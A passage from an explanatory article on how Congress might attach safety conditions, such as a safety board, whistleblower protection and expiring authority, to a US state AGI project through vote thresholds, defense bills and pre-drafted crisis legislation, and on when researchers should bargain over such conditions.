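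| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 173 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

If Democrats won both Louisiana runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. The Senate would still be harder, because an override would take a quarter of the Republicans there and only about a sixth in the House. The table's figures also hold only if every Democrat votes yes. Many of the new members won districts that Republicans expect to win back in 2028, and for each one who votes no, another Republican would have to vote yes.

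Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action. He thinks strong rules have little chance of getting 67 votes at today's level of concern.

These thresholds apply when Congress wants something the president does not. But if he wants money for a new project, he would need the votes of at least 43 House Democrats, even if Republicans won both Louisiana seats. The Democratic majority could therefore refuse to pass the funding, without any Republican votes, until the bill included a safety board. A president who expected this would have a strong reason to begin with compulsory orders or existing Pentagon funds.

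Congress can also act without the president's signature. Wiblin suggests that senators question nominees for AI posts and reject those whose views they oppose. Wiblin also suggests that committees make company staff testify under oath about models in training and any embarrassing safety tests they never published. Either house can issue subpoenas by majority vote. But Democratic leaders have limited time. WFTV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* reports that the party is preparing a 100-day agenda on living costs, along with investigations of Trump's finances.

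### Yearly defense bills

The most promising way to pass conditions is to attach them to a bill that the president needs anyway. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, usually with votes from both parties, and in recent years it has often attached the yearly intelligence bill to it. The armed services and intelligence committees that write these bills also oversee several of the agencies that might run a state AGI project. Forethought adds that it is easier to include a provision in a larger bill than to pass a separate one.

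Conditions have become law this way before. Defense acts created the nuclear Safety Board, strengthened its right of access and gave contractors' staff whistleblower protection. A veto of such a bill is also hard to sustain. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, the House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13 against him, in the only override of his first term.

Negotiators settle the final text in private, however, and can drop a controversial provision without a vote. In 2025 the Senate's version would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, and negotiators left it out. A condition would need a sponsor among the few members who negotiate the final text. The defense bill could also authorize the project, so advocates would have to read each year's drafts for clauses that do so without conditions.

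Wiblin suggests using these negotiations to get proper funding for the government's center for testing AI models. The center could then supply the experienced testers that a future safety board would need from its first day.

### A text that is ready for a crisis

Wiblin expects that only another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or create a majority large enough to override him. He thinks willingness to act could then become 10 or 100 times greater, and he wants people to draft good laws while they still have time to think.

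He expects political changes to affect the drafting. The public might want AI companies punished, and many of the legislators involved would be new to the subject. Politicians would need a simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence".

That slogan could easily lead to a state AGI project. If Congress banned companies from building superintelligence but exempted the government, the government would have a monopoly. Legislation drafted in advance should therefore specify whether the ban covers the government and, if not, put the conditions in the same section as the exemption.

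A crisis can also weaken safeguards. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks and gave officials surveillance powers that some of them had wanted for years. Their proposals were ready, while civil liberties groups had no alternatives ready, or at least none that a frightened Congress would pass. If the next shock is a Chinese breakthrough instead of an accident, Congress will want to spend money quickly. Advocates would need a version of their safety conditions for that case too, short enough to read overnight and written as part of a funding bill.

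### Rules with broad support and rules without it

Wiblin thinks both parties would support requiring AI companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft, tightening chip export controls and acting against chip smuggling. He sees less certain signs that large majorities support whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" that shut a system down. He knows of no large majority for slowing the race while AI is around the human level, though he considers that slowdown the minimum that safety requires.

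The popular rules would mostly restrain companies. A Republican senator who would require OpenAI to report its accidents might not require the same of a classified project under a Republican president. Support for conditions on the government is harder to predict, and the close House votes on surveillance in 2024 suggest that it may come from both parties but not be large.

An approval rule for training runs, a large reserve of computing power and promises to China have the least support, because each could slow an American project while a rival continues. Security rules are popular partly because they help the project win. Some of the conditions with moderate support might be easier to pass if they took effect in January 2029, because neither party knows who will be president then and each has reason to fear the other's control of AGI. But the delay would leave the current president unrestrained,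 and the project might start before the conditions apply.

### The full package or one or two conditions

Some advocates would ask for every condition. Hastings-Woodhouse's seven features depend on each other, and so do many other conditions. A safety board, for example, learns little if staff are afraid to talk to it. A long list also gives advocates something to trade away.

Others would put all their effort into one or two conditions that enforce themselves. For example, the project's legal authority could expire every two years unless both chambers voted to renew it, so nobody would need to detect a violation. A single demand is also easier to explain to voters and to write into a researchers' pledge. With ten conditions, a president could reject two, probably the ones that would let somebody stop him, and tell the public that he had agreed to 80 percent of the safety plan.

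In 1946, scientists focused almost entirely on one demand, civilian control of atomic energy, and won it. But civilian control left the president free to order as many bombs as he liked. A narrow demand works only if it is the right one, which is hard to know when nobody has run a state AGI project before.

The two approaches conflict less if advocates draft the full package but decide beforehand which condition they will not give up. The researchers' pledge would name only that one. If the government accepted every other condition but rejected that one, they would still oppose the project. This takes discipline, because a negotiator who has won eight conditions will find it hard to walk away.

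### Whether conditions would only decorate the project

Opponents of a state AGI project may see any negotiation over conditions as a mistake. Thierer, in an essay for the R Street Institute, rejects government control even when AI companies propose it. Many people who worry about AI would join him in opposing a secret race, but a list of conditions could divide these opponents. The most cautious researchers might join the project because it had a board, and the president could cite their presence as proof that the project was safe. If he later ignored the board, they would have helped build the system they feared.

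The 1946 campaign gives this objection some support. Civilian control reassured many scientists and much of the public, and the civilian commission then built thousands of nuclear weapons. But opposing the whole law is unlikely to have prevented this buildup, because the United States already had the bomb and soon faced a Soviet one.

The usual argument for negotiating conditions is convincing only if the government could manage without the researchers who would otherwise refuse to take part. In that case, it would start an AGI project for its own reasons, such as fear of China, and refusing to discuss conditions would leave the project without any. The argument fails if their refusal would stop the project, because agreeing to conditions might be what allows it to begin. Researchers would have to judge which situation they were in. If the absence of 150 specialists would delay the project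 by a year, they could reasonably bargain, but if nobody competent would join without them, they could prevent it.

Those who do bargain can reduce the risk of lending their names to something worse by saying publicly, before they join, which event would make them leave, such as a training run going ahead after the board refused it. They can also ask for a legal right to announce that the event has happened, without revealing classified details. Their departure would hurt the project less each year, but the public would learn that the condition had failed.
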